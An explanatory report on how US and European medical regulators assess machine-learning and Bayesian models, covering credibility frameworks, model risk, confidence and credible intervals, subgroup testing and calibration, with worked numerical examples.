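# How medical regulators judge Bayesian and machine-learning models and the uncertainty they report

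## What regulators decide, and the statistics they use

Medical regulators decide whether companies may sell medicines and medical devices, mostly on evidence that the companies submit. A growing share of that evidence comes from models. A machine-learning model learns patterns from data on past patients to make predictions about new ones. A Bayesian analysis combines what people knew before a study with the study's results, and gives its answer as a probability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports in *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* that its drug centre counted more than 500 submissions with artificial intelligence (AI) components between 2016 and 2023. Regulators must judge whether the model in such a submission is right often enough, and whether to believe the uncertainty that the company reports with it.

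### The agencies and their decisions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both medicines and devices, through separate centres. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research covers most medicines. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research covers vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, and the Center for Devices and Radiological Health covers devices, including software that counts as a device.

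A new drug needs *approval*, which means that the agency has found the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks for the intended use, as the FDA explains in its guide for consumers. The riskiest devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need approval too. Most moderate-risk devices get *clearance* instead: the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Clearance therefore rests on a comparison with an older product. (A company that advertises itself as "FDA registered" has neither. The FDA warns that registration only puts a facility on a list.)

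In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines through its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, and the European Commission grants or refuses the marketing authorisation. Independent organisations called notified bodies check most devices, which no public authority authorises, and the member states designate and supervise those bodies, as the patient-education group EUPATI explains in *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*. *Certification* means a notified body has found that a device meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer may then put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the Union. Low-risk devices do not need a notified body's check. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines and oversees devices, though private approved bodies do much of the device certification.

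*Qualification* applies to methods rather than products. The regulator accepts that a way of generating evidence is good enough for a stated use, which the agencies call the method's context of use. The EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies for medicine development (QoNM)* reserves the procedure for methods that several developers could apply to several medicines. Qualification is voluntary, and the EMA will accept an unqualified method in a single application if the data show that the method is fit for that purpose.

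Most of what regulators have written about models is guidance, which is not legally binding. US law requires a company to show that its drug is safe and effective. FDA guidance describes how the agency currently thinks a company might do so, and "should" indicates a recommendation. In practice, a company that takes a different approach has to persuade reviewers that it is as good.

Several of the main texts are also unfinished. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers models used as evidence about drugs, was still a draft on the FDA's website in June 2026. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) came out as a draft in January 2026 and had not been finalized by early December. The agency's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device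 Clinical Trials* is final. Europe is further behind the FDA on Bayesian methods. The EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists the questions that a future document on these methods should answer, and schedules the final version for June 2028.

The FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026. Its pages currently contain both terms, which may confuse readers who look up these documents.

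### Three roles for a model

The word "model" turns up in three quite different places, and a regulator asks different things of it in each.

A model can itself be the product, as with software that reads chest scans and marks suspected tumours. The manufacturer wants to sell the software to hospitals, so the regulator makes a decision about the model itself, under the rules for medical devices.

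A company developing a drug can use a model to produce evidence or to carry out part of the development work. The FDA's AI draft gives a hypothetical example in which Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant therefore spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose, but the results showed that some participants were at low risk. For the next trial, the company proposes using a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and sending those at low risk home. The model is not a product for sale, but the regulator cares about it because a wrong prediction could leave someone at home, far from treatment, when the reaction starts.

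The model can also be the statistical analysis of a trial. Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria, prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. According to the FDA's Bayesian draft, the main analysis of Rebyota's phase 3 trial (the large, late trial meant to settle whether a treatment works) used a Bayesian model to bring in data from an earlier phase 2 trial. The model combined the data from both trials into one estimate of how well the treatment works, and made no predictions about individual patients. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

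These categories overlap slightly. The model that sorts Drug A's participants might itself meet the legal definition of a device, depending on its intended use, and the AI draft leaves that question to other documents. A machine-learning model can also use Bayesian methods internally.

### Bayes' theorem, with ten patients

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of data. For a hypothesis H and data D:

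P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior* probability, the probability of H before the data came in. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*, how probable the data would be if H were true. P(H | D) is the *posterior* probability. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

Suppose that the standard treatment helps 20% of patients, and that a new drug either does no better or helps 40%. Before the trial the two possibilities look equally likely. Ten patients take the drug and five respond. If the true rate were 40%, exactly five responders would turn up in about 20% of such trials (0.2007). If it were 20%, they would turn up in under 3% (0.0264). So the posterior probability that the drug helps 40% of patients is

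(0.5 × 0.2007) / (0.5 × 0.2007 + 0.5 × 0.0264) = 0.88

A more sceptical reader, who has watched nine in ten similar drugs fail, starts from a prior of 0.1. The same ten patients raise that probability to only 0.46. Both readers calculated correctly, but with so few patients the result depends heavily on the prior, which is why regulators want to know where the prior came from.

In real analyses, the drug's response rate can be anything from 0 to 100%, not just one of two values. A *prior distribution* spreads probability over this range, and updating it with the data gives a *posterior distribution*. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. If the prior treats every response rate as equally likely, five responders out of ten patients give a 95% credible interval from 23% to 77%.

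The more familiar *confidence interval* comes from conventional, or frequentist, statistics, which judges a method by how it would perform over many repeated studies. For the same data, the usual exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%. This is close to the credible interval but has a different meaning. The credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, provided one accepts the prior and the model. The confidence interval needs no prior, but its 95% means only that, over many repeated studies, at least 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true rate. It does not give the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate.

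### Error rates, and what ICH E9 allows

Frequentist trials must also define in advance what counts as success. The *Type I error rate* is the probability that the trial succeeds when the treatment has no effect. *Power* is the probability that it succeeds when the treatment has an effect of a stated size.

The ten-patient trial shows the trade-off between Type I error rate and power. If the company declares success when at least five patients respond, a drug no better than the standard 20% would pass with probability 0.033, and a drug that helps 40% would pass with probability 0.37. The convention for drug trials, which the FDA restates in its Bayesian draft, is a Type I error rate of at most 0.025 (one-sided, meaning that only errors in the treatment's favour count) and power of 80% or 90%. A threshold of five responders meets neither standard. Raising it to six lowers the Type I error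 rate to 0.006 but also lowers the power to 0.17. The trial would need about 40 patients to keep the Type I error rate within the limit with power near 80%.

With five responders, the reader who began at even odds is 88% sure that the drug works, but the trial fails the conventional test. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The test limits the Type I error rate, which is how often a useless drug would pass. The 88% is a posterior probability, meaning the probability that the drug works given the trial's results. Whether a Bayesian trial must also respect the 0.025 limit on Type I error is still disputed.

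The limit is a convention and does not appear in US law. On this point, US and European regulators cite ICH E9, a 1998 guideline on trial statistics from the body through which regulators and industry harmonise their technical requirements. The guideline permits Bayesian methods "when the reasons for their use are clear" and the conclusions are "sufficiently robust". That sentence does not specify what counts as a clear reason or how to measure robustness. The EMA concedes in its concept paper that its position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials (those meant to prove that a treatment works) is unclear.

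Statistical success, by either method, is not enough for approval. In *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*, the statistician Peter van de Ven describes current European practice as a sequence in which the trial subjects the claim of efficacy to a severe test, and the result then feeds into an assessment of benefits against risks. A drug can pass the test and still be rejected because its benefits don't outweigh its risks, or because its maker hasn't shown enough about its safety or quality.

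### Measuring a prediction model

Prediction models need other measures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants in the Drug A example will have the dangerous reaction. The model marks 45 of those 50 as high-risk and correctly marks 760 of the other 950 as low-risk, so they can go home.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model labels high-risk, here 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the model does not label high-risk, here 760 of 950, or 80%. To interpret a patient's high-risk label, a doctor also needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of people labeled high-risk who have the reaction, here 45 of 235, or 19%. Bayes' theorem gives this value from the sensitivity, the specificity and the 5% base rate, which serves as the prior. In a population where only 1% have the reaction, the same sensitivity and specificity would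 give a positive predictive value of about 4%.

Most models produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a participant stays in hospital. A lower cut-off catches more reactions but also keeps more people in hospital unnecessarily. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of people without the reaction who are wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. The *area under the ROC curve* summarises the curve as the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the reaction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scores give an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

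A model can rank participants correctly and still give them the wrong risks. *Calibration of predictions* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among participants whom the model gives a 10% risk, about 10% should have the reaction. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking and the area under the curve unchanged, but every risk is now half what it should be. If the company sends home everyone with a predicted risk under 5%, it will endanger people by sending them home when their actual risk is between 5% and 10%.

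The FDA's AI draft lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the area under the ROC curve among the measures a company might report, and the EMA expects sensitivity and specificity for a method submitted for qualification. The FDA's list does not name calibration of predictions, but the agency separately asks how well predictions agree with observed data. The AI draft uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a trained model's output, while the Bayesian draft uses it to mean choosing a success threshold that keeps the Type I error rate under its limit.

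### Uncertain about what?

The numbers above are all estimates, but "the model's uncertainty" can mean several things, and evidence about one may not help in judging another.

The model's average performance is uncertain because its sensitivity of 90% was measured in only 50 people who had the reaction. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%, and at the low end the model would miss more than one reaction in five. The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. More test data will narrow the interval.

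Uncertainty about one patient's prediction is different from uncertainty about the model's sensitivity. Suppose the model gives a participant a 2% risk. A second model, trained just as carefully on a different sample of patients, might give the same participant 12%, and the training data might not have included anyone much like them. A test set ten times as large would give a more precise estimate of sensitivity but might not settle whether either is true. The AI draft separately requests an account of how the company estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

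A trial's estimate of a treatment effect is uncertain whether or not machine learning is involved. The effect is an average over a population, such as how much Rebyota lowers the rate of repeat infection, and a confidence or credible interval shows how precisely the trial estimates it. Enrolling more patients narrows the interval. In a Bayesian analysis, a more confident prior also narrows it, without new patients.

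## How a model is judged for a stated use

A model can be good enough for one job and too unreliable for another. When a model supplies evidence about a drug, the FDA therefore judges it for one stated use, and asks for more proof the more harm a mistake could do. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI divides the work into seven steps, most of which fall to the company:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
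2. Define the model's *context of use*, meaning its role and scope in answering that question.
3. Assess the *model risk*, the chance that the model's output leads to a harmful wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish the model's *credibility*, which is trust in its performance for this use, backed by evidence.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

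The draft applies to laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing, and safety monitoring after approval. It does not apply to drug discovery, or to office work such as writing a submission, unless that work affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

The FDA does not seem to have finalised the draft since June 2026. Its running list for the drug centre, *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, includes no final version between January and October 20, 2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer had left. The acting commissioner said that AI was still a top priority.

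### The question and the context of use

The draft works through two hypothetical examples. In the first, the question is which participants can safely go home after a dose of Drug A. In the second, the question is whether vials of Drug B, an injectable medicine, contain the specified volume. Each vial holds several doses, and the manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from camera images.

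Neither question is about a model. A doctor could answer the first, and a technician with a measuring cylinder could answer the second. In the next step, the company describes what the model will do and how much will depend on it.

For Drug A, only the model's prediction determines who goes home. For Drug B, the model checks for vials with the wrong volume, but staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch before releasing the batch. The company has to mention any such evidence beyond the model in the context of use, because it affects how much a mistake by the model matters.

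The same software can have several contexts of use. Suppose everyone in the Drug A trial stayed in hospital, and nurses used the model only to decide whom to check on first. The model would still miss one reaction in ten, but the participants having those reactions would already be close to treatment. Evidence that satisfied the FDA for this use would not show that the model could safely be used to decide who goes home.

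### Influence and consequence

Model risk has two components. *Model influence* is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong, and the FDA recommends considering both the severity and likelihood of the harm. The company rates influence and consequence separately. Decision consequence depends only on the question, so a company can't lower it by relying less on the model.

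| | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Who can go home after a dose? | Do the vials hold the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Measured volume in a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a life-threatening reaction far from treatment | High: a wrong volume can cause medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

For the last row, the draft has a chart in which risk rises with either component. It gives no formula, so the ratings depend on the judgement of the company and the FDA.

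The Drug B rating is more debatable than the draft suggests. Suppose a batch of 10,000 vials contains ten underfilled ones, and staff measure 20 vials chosen at random. They have about a 2% chance of picking any of the ten. If a faulty pump had underfilled a fifth of the batch, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one bad vial. Batch sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread faults but very poor at finding isolated bad vials, which only the model is likely to catch. A reviewer who worried mainly about isolated vials could reasonably rate the model's influence, and therefore the model risk, as high.

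Disagreements like this are one reason the FDA urges companies to discuss the rating early. A company that wants feedback should bring at least its question, context of use, risk rating and proposed tests. It can provide the details after the FDA has responded.

### What the company has to show

The risk rating determines how much evidence the company needs. For some low-risk models, the FDA may request only minimal information. For a high-risk model, it may request everything on the draft's list and more. The company should also set stricter performance criteria for a high-risk model and describe them in more detail.

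The Drug A model is high-risk, so its developers should expect to explain nearly everything about how they built it. That includes the model's inputs and outputs, its type and why they chose it, and how they selected the patient characteristics it uses. It also includes who the patients in the data were, how each was judged to have had the reaction or not, and what the developers did to prevent *overfitting*, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not recur in new patients.

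The data come in three parts. Developers fit the model to *training data* and use *tuning data* to choose between versions of it. They then measure the finished model's performance on *test data*, which should be independent of the other two. The FDA suggests data from a different clinical trial or health care system. If any data served both development and testing, the company has to explain why that was appropriate. (Many machine-learning researchers call the tuning data "validation data". The FDA avoids the term, which sounds to most people in medicine like proof that the model works.)

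The company has to show that its independent test data also suit the context of use. If earlier trials of Drug A enrolled mostly people under 50 and the next one will enroll people over 70, good results in the younger group are weak evidence of how the model will perform in the older one. If a doctor can overrule the model, the company should test the doctor and the model together, since doctors may ignore correct warnings or accept wrong ones. At this step, the FDA also asks for confidence intervals and for the uncertainty of individual predictions.

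The company then runs the tests and writes a credibility assessment report. The company agrees with the FDA on whether to submit the report or keep it ready for an inspection.

In most drug applications, the model is used once, on a fixed set of data. The vial-checking model would run for years, during which the factory might change its lighting or glass supplier. The FDA expects the manufacturer to keep monitoring the model's performance, to decide in advance what will trigger a new test, and to repeat parts of the plan after a significant change. If a change affects performance, the manufacturer should report it to the agency.

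### When the evidence falls short

The Drug A model described earlier would send home 765 of 1,000 participants, and five of those 765 would go on to have the dangerous reaction. Suppose that the FDA considers this too many. The draft offers five ways forward, here with possible applications to Drug A:

- The company can add other evidence, which reduces the model's influence. A doctor could examine everyone whom the model labels low-risk.
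- It can test the model more rigorously or add development data, for instance from more patients who had the reaction.
- It can introduce controls that limit the harm, such as having low-risk participants spend the night in a hotel next to the hospital.
- It can change the modelling approach.
- It can conclude that the model is inadequate for this use, and abandon or revise the context of use. The model might still help nurses decide whom to check on first.

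More data or a different kind of model might reduce the number of errors. The doctor and the hotel make those errors less dangerous without changing the model. Counting such safeguards is sensible, but it also gives companies an easy way to lower a risk rating on paper. A doctor who sees the same laboratory values as the model, and knows the model's output, may just agree with it. The added evidence should count only as far as it could help catch the model's mistakes, which the company can measure by testing the doctor and the model together.

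### A standard written for physics

The FDA acknowledges in a footnote that it took the main ideas of the first three steps from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging computer models of medical devices. The AI draft also refers readers to the agency's November 2023 guidance on such models, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, for how to rate the consequence of a decision.

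The two Vs stand for verification and validation. Suppose engineers simulate a stent, a small metal mesh tube that holds an artery open, to find out whether it will crack after years of heartbeats. *Verification* is checking that the computer solves the equations correctly. The engineers run the program on problems with known answers, and repeat the simulation on finer and finer grids until the result stops changing. *Validation* is checking that the equations describe real stents well enough for the purpose. For example, the engineers might flex real stents on a test bench and compare the results with the simulation. *Uncertainty quantification* is working out how far off the prediction could be. The engineers know the stiffness of the metal and the pressure in the artery only within ranges, so they vary both and see how much the prediction changes.

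The standard's questions about context of use and model risk apply just as well to a learned model, because they concern the decision and not how the model works. The standard's technical checks are less suited to learned models.

Verification shows much less about a learned model than about a stent simulation. The EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) defines verification as making sure that the code is free of errors, that the equations are correct and correctly programmed, and that the calculations are accurate. The Drug A model could pass all these checks and still give bad predictions because it was trained on data from the wrong patients. A stent simulation starts from laws of mechanics that engineers have tested for centuries, but there is no known equivalent law for predicting who will react badly to Drug A.

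Validation matters more for a learned model than for a physics-based one, and is harder to do. The laws of mechanics give engineers some reason to trust a simulation under conditions slightly different from those on the test bench. A learned model may fail in patients who differ from its training data in ways that nobody thought to check. It may also have enough adjustable parameters to memorise its training data, and then good results on those data mean almost nothing. A physics-based model with only a few fitted values is much less able to memorise, so engineers have less need for the strict separation of test data that the FDA asks for.

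Uncertainty quantification also differs between the stent model and the Drug A model. The stent engineers can list the uncertain inputs and measure a range for each. Much of the uncertainty in the Drug A model comes from which patients happened to be in the training data, and varying a participant's laboratory values won't reveal it.

The difference is one of degree, since models of the human body often mix known biology with values fitted to data. Some European regulators also think the difference matters. A speaker from the EMA's Methodology Working Party described at least some AI as "fundamentally different modelling" in EFSPI's *Navigating priorities from regulatory perspective* (2025), slides for a meeting of pharmaceutical statisticians that give the speaker's personal views. The FDA seems to have made a similar distinction. It took the first three steps from the engineering standard,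 but the list of evidence it wrote for step 4 deals mostly with data.

### M15 and the European documents

The FDA's AI guidance is still a draft, but a final international guideline, ICH M15, already covers much of the same material. M15 comes from the same harmonisation body as the E9 guideline on trial statistics. It covers *model-informed drug development*, the use of computer models to combine data and existing knowledge, for example to predict how a drug's effect changes with the dose. Its list of methods includes machine learning. ICH adopted M15 in January 2026, the FDA issued it as final guidance in June, and it took effect in the European Union on July 23. The final version differs little from the 2024 draft, according to *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff.

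M15 also borrows from ASME V&V 40, so it shares the question of interest, context of use, model influence and model risk with the FDA's first three steps. A company enters all four in a table, rates influence, consequence and risk as low, medium or high, and justifies each rating in writing.

The FDA's draft and the EMA's text of M15 can lead to different risk ratings. When a model's influence and consequence differ, M15 allows the more important of the two to determine the model risk, as long as the company explains why. The vial-checking model has low influence and high consequence. It is medium risk under the FDA's draft, but a company or regulator could argue for high risk under M15.

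M15 adds a rating called *model impact*, which measures how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. A model can have low risk but high impact if it replaces a familiar study with something new and little depends on the answer. A high impact rating is a reason for the company and the regulator to talk early. Under M15, the company should also set technical criteria for the model in advance and explain how they match the model risk. The model's results count as evidence only after it has passed this assessment.

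Europe has a separate document on AI, the EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which is final. It covers more than the FDA's draft, including every stage listed in the EMA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*, from drug discovery to the period after authorisation. It also divides risk differently, using "high patient risk" for systems that affect patients' safety and "high regulatory impact" for those that substantially affect a regulator's decision. The Drug A model would clearly pose a high patient risk. A model that measured tumours on scans for a trial's main result might never endanger a participant, but could lead the EMA to authorise a drug that does not work.

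The EMA will accept some "black box" models, whose reasoning people cannot follow, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *EMA’s finalised reflection paper on the use of AI* notes. The FDA's draft doesn't rule them out either, and it endorses no particular technique. Because these models are hard to understand, the FDA asks in the draft for a full account of how the company developed them.

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles, which appear in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They call for a clear context of use, validation in proportion to the model risk, tests of the complete system including the people who use it, and scheduled monitoring afterwards. Each principle is a sentence or two long, and none explains how to meet it. Their main value is that a company can now describe a model's use and risk to both agencies in the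 same terms, although the agencies may still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

### No pass mark

None of these documents sets a minimum sensitivity, a maximum error rate or a required number of test patients. Instead, the company proposes a criterion and the FDA responds. If the Drug A model were used, about one participant in 150 would be sent home and then have a life-threatening reaction, and the FDA's draft gives no basis for judging whether that is acceptable. The draft's two examples do not help here because they stop at step 3, just before the company must decide how much evidence to collect.

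This makes it hard for a company to estimate the cost of using a model before talking to the FDA, and two review teams could set different standards for similar models. At least one European regulator sees a need for something more concrete. The slides from the EFSPI meeting include turning M15 and related guidance into "operational, verifiable criteria" among the work still to do.

The FDA defends flexibility by arguing that the right tests depend on details of each drug's development that a hypothetical example can't capture. In the notice announcing the draft, the agency also described the use of AI in drug development as "broad and rapidly evolving" (quoted in Craven 2025, *AI in drug development*).

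The Drug A numbers support the FDA on this point. If a model just met a fixed requirement of 90% sensitivity, five in every 1,000 people would be sent home and then have the reaction. If the reaction were five times rarer, that number would fall to one. If everyone stayed in hospital, no one would have the reaction at home. A single threshold would be too lax for some of these situations and needlessly strict for others.

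That is a good argument against one number for every model, but a weaker one against publishing complete examples that show which criteria reviewers accepted and why they accepted them. The FDA has plenty of cases to draw on. Its drug centre had received more than 800 submissions with AI components by December 2025, according to Tala Fakhouri, quoted in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach to AI* (Eglovitch, 2025). Fakhouri had been the drug centre's contact for the draft before moving to the consultancy Parexel.

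Fakhouri's own criticism was about scope. Companies also use AI to run trials and make drugs in ways that never appear in a submission but that FDA inspectors can still examine, and Fakhouri called for more guidance on these grey areas. The FDA's drug centre plans two drafts that may address some of these, though it is not obliged to publish either. The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) includes one on the quality of AI in drug manufacturing, and Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported in July that the centre had added another on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

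## Uncertainty about a model's measured performance

The FDA's device draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), repeats word for word the drug draft's request for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The device draft covers models that are themselves the product. It gives far more statistical detail than the drug draft, so it is the better guide to what the agency's statisticians expect.

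The device draft from January 2025 is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA had put the final version among its top priorities for the following 12 months.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a company wants to sell software that finds lung cancer on chest scans. Before testing it, the company locks the model, meaning it makes no more changes. The FDA wants to know which version the company tested and how it differs from the version for sale. Otherwise, developers could keep adjusting the model until it happened to do well on the test patients. If ten versions were all slightly too weak and each had a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 22%.

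A model need not stay locked for the product's whole life. The final version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and the FDA suggests at least three US sites in different regions, because a model can learn the habits of one clinic. If doctors there always place a ruler next to a melanoma before photographing it, the model may learn to look for rulers. More photographs from the same clinic would also contain rulers, so the model would pass the test. Photographs from another clinic could reveal the fault, but only if doctors there don't do the same.

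The company also needs a *reference standard*, the best available way to determine which patients have the disease. For lung cancer this might be a biopsy. For other conditions it may be the majority opinion of several doctors, and the FDA then asks about their qualifications and how often they disagreed. The people who set the reference standard should not see the model's output.

Finally, the company sets a *performance goal* before the test and justifies it clinically, for example with published studies. The software in this example has to show a sensitivity above 85%. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis that ignores sampling error, so an estimate above 85% is not enough. Usually, the lower limit of the estimate's 95% confidence interval must be above 85%.

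### 178 patients out of 200

The software detects 178 of 200 patients with lung cancer, or 89%. A common way to calculate the interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps every true sensitivity *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the result:

|0.89 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200)

Solving this for *p* gives an interval from 83.9% to 92.6%. The lower limit is below 85%, so the software misses its goal.

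A Bayesian analysis gives a similar result. With a uniform prior, which treats every sensitivity as equally likely, the posterior is a beta distribution whose parameters, 179 and 23, are the numbers of detected and missed cancers, each increased by one. The posterior probability that the sensitivity exceeds 85% is 0.94. The device draft sets no threshold for this probability, but the natural counterpart of its 0.025 limit on the Type I error rate would be 0.975, and 0.94 is below that.

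| Cancers detected | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval | Posterior probability that sensitivity exceeds 85% | Goal met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 178 of 200 | 89% | 83.9% to 92.6% | 0.94 | No |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 0.976 | Yes |
| 356 of 400 | 89% | 85.6% to 91.7% | 0.988 | Yes |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 0.63 | No |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 0.967 | No |

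Two more detections, making 180 out of 200, would have been enough under the Wilson method, which gives a lower limit of 85.06%. The exact method used for the ten-patient trial gives 84.98%, which falls just short. The company should therefore name its method in the analysis plan, before anyone has seen the results.

Requiring the lower limit to clear the goal can fail a model that detected 89% when the goal was 85%, but it also makes software that falls short of the goal less likely to pass by chance. If the FDA looked only at the estimate, software with a true sensitivity of 83% would reach 85% in about a quarter of tests with 200 patients. Under the lower-limit requirement, it would pass well under 1% of the time.

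Good software often fails too. If the true sensitivity is 89%, a test with 200 cancer patients has only a 38% chance of meeting the goal. With about 310 cancer patients, the software would pass if it again detected 89% of them, but in a new test it would detect a smaller share about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 580 patients with cancer. It also needs enough patients without cancer to test the specificity. If the software has an 80% chance of passing each test and must pass both, its overall chance of success is only 64%.

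Finding 580 patients with cancer is expensive, because if 2% of the people scanned have cancer, it takes about 29,000 scans. A company can instead pick scans from an archive of known cancers. This works for measuring sensitivity if the archive has the usual mix of easy and difficult cases, but the positive predictive value measured this way will be far too high.

### A subgroup of 20

Software with an overall sensitivity of 89% can still work badly for a particular group of patients. The FDA asks for results broken down by factors such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment.

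Suppose that 20 of the 200 cancer patients had their scans on an older type of scanner, and the software detected 18 of them. As the table shows, the true sensitivity on these scanners could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Even if the software detected all 20, it would not meet the goal of 85% by either the Wilson or the Bayesian method. If the true sensitivity were only 70%, the software would still detect at least 17 of the 20 about one time in ten.

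Small groups also produce false alarms. If the company divides its 200 patients into ten groups of 20, and the true sensitivity is 89% in all of them, there is nearly an even chance that at least one group will show 75% or less. A Bayesian analysis could reduce false alarms by pulling each group's estimate towards the average, but it could also make a group with a real problem look better than it is.

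The FDA accepts these limits. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients to support it statistically. For other subgroups, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in its device draft. It does not say how many that is, or how bad a result in 20 patients must be before it restricts the product's use.

### Why 200 results may be worth only 100

The Wilson interval assumes that the 200 results are independent, but they may not be. If the company counted 200 tumours in 100 patients, a patient whose first tumour was hard to see might well have a second that was also hard to see. The second result would then add less information than a result from a new patient.

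Statisticians often approximate the loss with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of results, *m* is the number in each cluster, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar the results within a cluster are, usually on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With two tumours per patient and a ρ of 0.5, the 200 results provide about as much information as 133 independent ones.

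Hospitals are clusters too, because their scanners, staff and patients differ. Suppose the 200 patients came from four hospitals, 50 from each, and ρ was only 0.02. Because the clusters are large, even this weak correlation cuts the effective number of patients to about 101. The interval around 89% would run from about 81% to 94%, leaving the software further from its goal.

The FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements on the same patient makes confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy it suggests is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. It includes all of a patient's results each time it draws that patient. It then calculates the sensitivity on the new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and sets the interval from the spread of the sensitivities.

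The device draft is less clear about differences between hospitals. It asks for results from each site but does not say that the overall interval should allow for those differences. With only three sites, allowing for them would make the interval much wider. A simple interval based on the three site averages multiplies the standard error by 4.30 instead of 1.96, because three hospitals are too few to estimate well how much hospitals vary. Three sites may be enough to show that a model works at only one of them, but they are a weak basis for predicting its performance across the country.

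### Errors that no interval shows

The reference standard can be wrong. If ten of the 200 "cancer patients" did not have cancer, and the software correctly cleared all ten, it would have found 178 of 190 real cancers, or 94%, and easily met its goal. Errors in the reference standard can also make the software look better than it is. If radiologists set the standard by looking at the same scans, they may overlook the same faint tumours as the software, and those misses are not counted. Testing more patients in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting either error. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard, but not to include it in the confidence interval.

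Some software also rejects scans it classes as poor quality. Suppose the company had started with 220 cancer patients, and the software had rejected the scans of 20 of them. Some of those scans may have been clear but difficult. The FDA recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected scan as a failure, which gives 178 of 220, or 81%.

### Checking predicted probabilities

If the software reports a probability of cancer instead of a yes or no, the company also has to check how well calibrated the probabilities are. The usual way is to sort the test patients into groups by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its patients who had cancer.

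Suppose a model predicts an average cancer risk of 10% for a group of 200 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have cancer. The observed rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 21%, so the predictions for this group are too low. If the group had only 40 patients and six had cancer, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would run from 7% to 29%, and the company could not tell whether the predictions were right. A report that it "found no significant difference" in such a small group would be poor evidence that the predictions were well calibrated.

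A plot of each group's observed frequency against its predicted risk shows where the errors are. Good predictions lie along the diagonal. Statisticians also fit a model that relates the outcomes to the predicted risks on a log-odds scale and check its slope, which should ideally be 1. A slope below 1 means the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, a common result of overfitting.

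Half the patients in an archived test set might have cancer, compared with 2% of those who will use the product. Predicted risks that match the cancer rate in the archive would be far too high for the clinic.

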